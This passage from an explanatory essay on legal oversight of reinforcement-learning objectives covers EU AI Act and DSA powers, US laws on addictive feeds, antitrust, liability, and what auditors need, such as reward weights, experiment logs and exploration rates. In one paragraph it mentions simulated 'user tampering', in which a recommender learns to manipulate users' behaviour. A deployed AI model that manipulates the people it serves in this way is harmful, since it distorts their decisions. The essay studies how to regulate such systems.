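In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for the listed uses and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

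The Act also bans, whatever a system is used for, subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distortion is the objective or the effect, so a company could not defend itself just by showing that its reward was harmless. The user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated would be a hard case. Nobody designed the technique, so lawyers could dispute whether it was "purposefully" manipulative, and an authority would still have to prove significant harm.

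### American laws on feeds for minors

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws define such a feed mainly by its use of data about the user or the user's device to select or rank posts. They therefore restrict what the system may observe but not what it is rewarded for. A platform could comply by showing every teenager the same videos, chosen because teenagers as a group watch them longest. The feed would probably be less absorbing without personal data, but its objective would still be watch time.

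Companies challenge these laws as restrictions on speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression. It did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond solely to users' behaviour. A feed that applies a company's editorial judgement may therefore have stronger protection than one that only follows engagement, which gives courts a reason to examine what a ranking system optimises. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while the case continued, but blocked a rule about displaying like counts.

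### Antitrust, liability and administrative law

In their earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues look to antitrust, liability and administrative law for ways to limit reinforcement learning. They argue that the main risks of a predictive model lie in its outputs, while those of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task. They want courts and regulators to be able to examine that specification, using reward reports as evidence.

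Antitrust courts often apply a *rule of reason*, weighing a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Applying this rule to pricing software could require a court to examine the software's reward. A seller whose system is rewarded only for its own profit is in a different position from one whose system is also rewarded for rivals' profits. But the simulations by Calvano and colleagues produced high prices even though each seller's system was rewarded only for its own profit, so such a reward would not be enough to show that the pricing is competitive.

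Liability often depends on *foreseeability*, or whether a reasonable person would have expected the harm. A log like the one in the Project Flow story could show that officials knew in April what the residents discovered in June. This would help an injured person, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the log vague. Compulsory record-keeping would reduce that incentive. Damages also come after the harm, and a court that awards them does not necessarily tell the company what to maximise instead.

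Administrative law fits public agencies best. An agency that must give reasons for its decisions could also have to explain why it rewards one result over another. The IRS, for example, would have to defend targeting overclaimed credits instead of total unpaid tax. Administrative law is the most direct of the three routes because it addresses the choice of objective and doesn't require proof of injury to competition or to a particular person's health. It would not apply to a private company's feed unless a regulator had authority over it.

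### What an auditor would need

To check an objective, an auditor needs more than the current formula. In the table, "platforms" means those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Record | What it would show | What EU law can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code and weights | Whether the system maximises what the company says it does | The Commission can order access to platforms' algorithms. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code if other checks are not enough |
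| History of the weights | When the objective changed, and what else was happening then | Platforms must keep the documents behind their risk assessments for three years, but the DSA does not specifically require a dated list of weights |
| Experiment logs | Which results led staff to launch or reject a version | Platforms must explain their testing on request, and developers of high-risk systems must keep dated test reports |
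| Exploration rate | How far the records can show what a different objective would have done | Neither law mentions it, though the Commission could ask a platform for it |

Some of these powers have worked in practice. The Commission's TikTok investigation drew on the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to formal requests for information. Independent auditors also check the largest platforms every year, at the platforms' expense, and are entitled to the data they need. Academic researchers have had more trouble getting data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave them inadequate access, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*.

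Experiment logs can matter more than the code, because staff may choose between versions using a metric that is not part of any reward. At Facebook, the evidence that Zuckerberg would not accept a large loss of "meaningful social interactions" was in a memo. An auditor who read only the ranking code would have seen the existing weights but not the reason a proposed correction never launched.

The exploration rate determines what an auditor can learn from past data. If a feed picks 1% of its videos at random, ten million recommendations include about 100,000 random ones. An auditor could use these to estimate how often teenagers would watch or reject videos under a different ranking. As in any off-policy evaluation, the auditor also needs the probability with which the feed chose each video. A regulator can require a company to log these probabilities in future, but the company can't supply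 past ones it didn't save.
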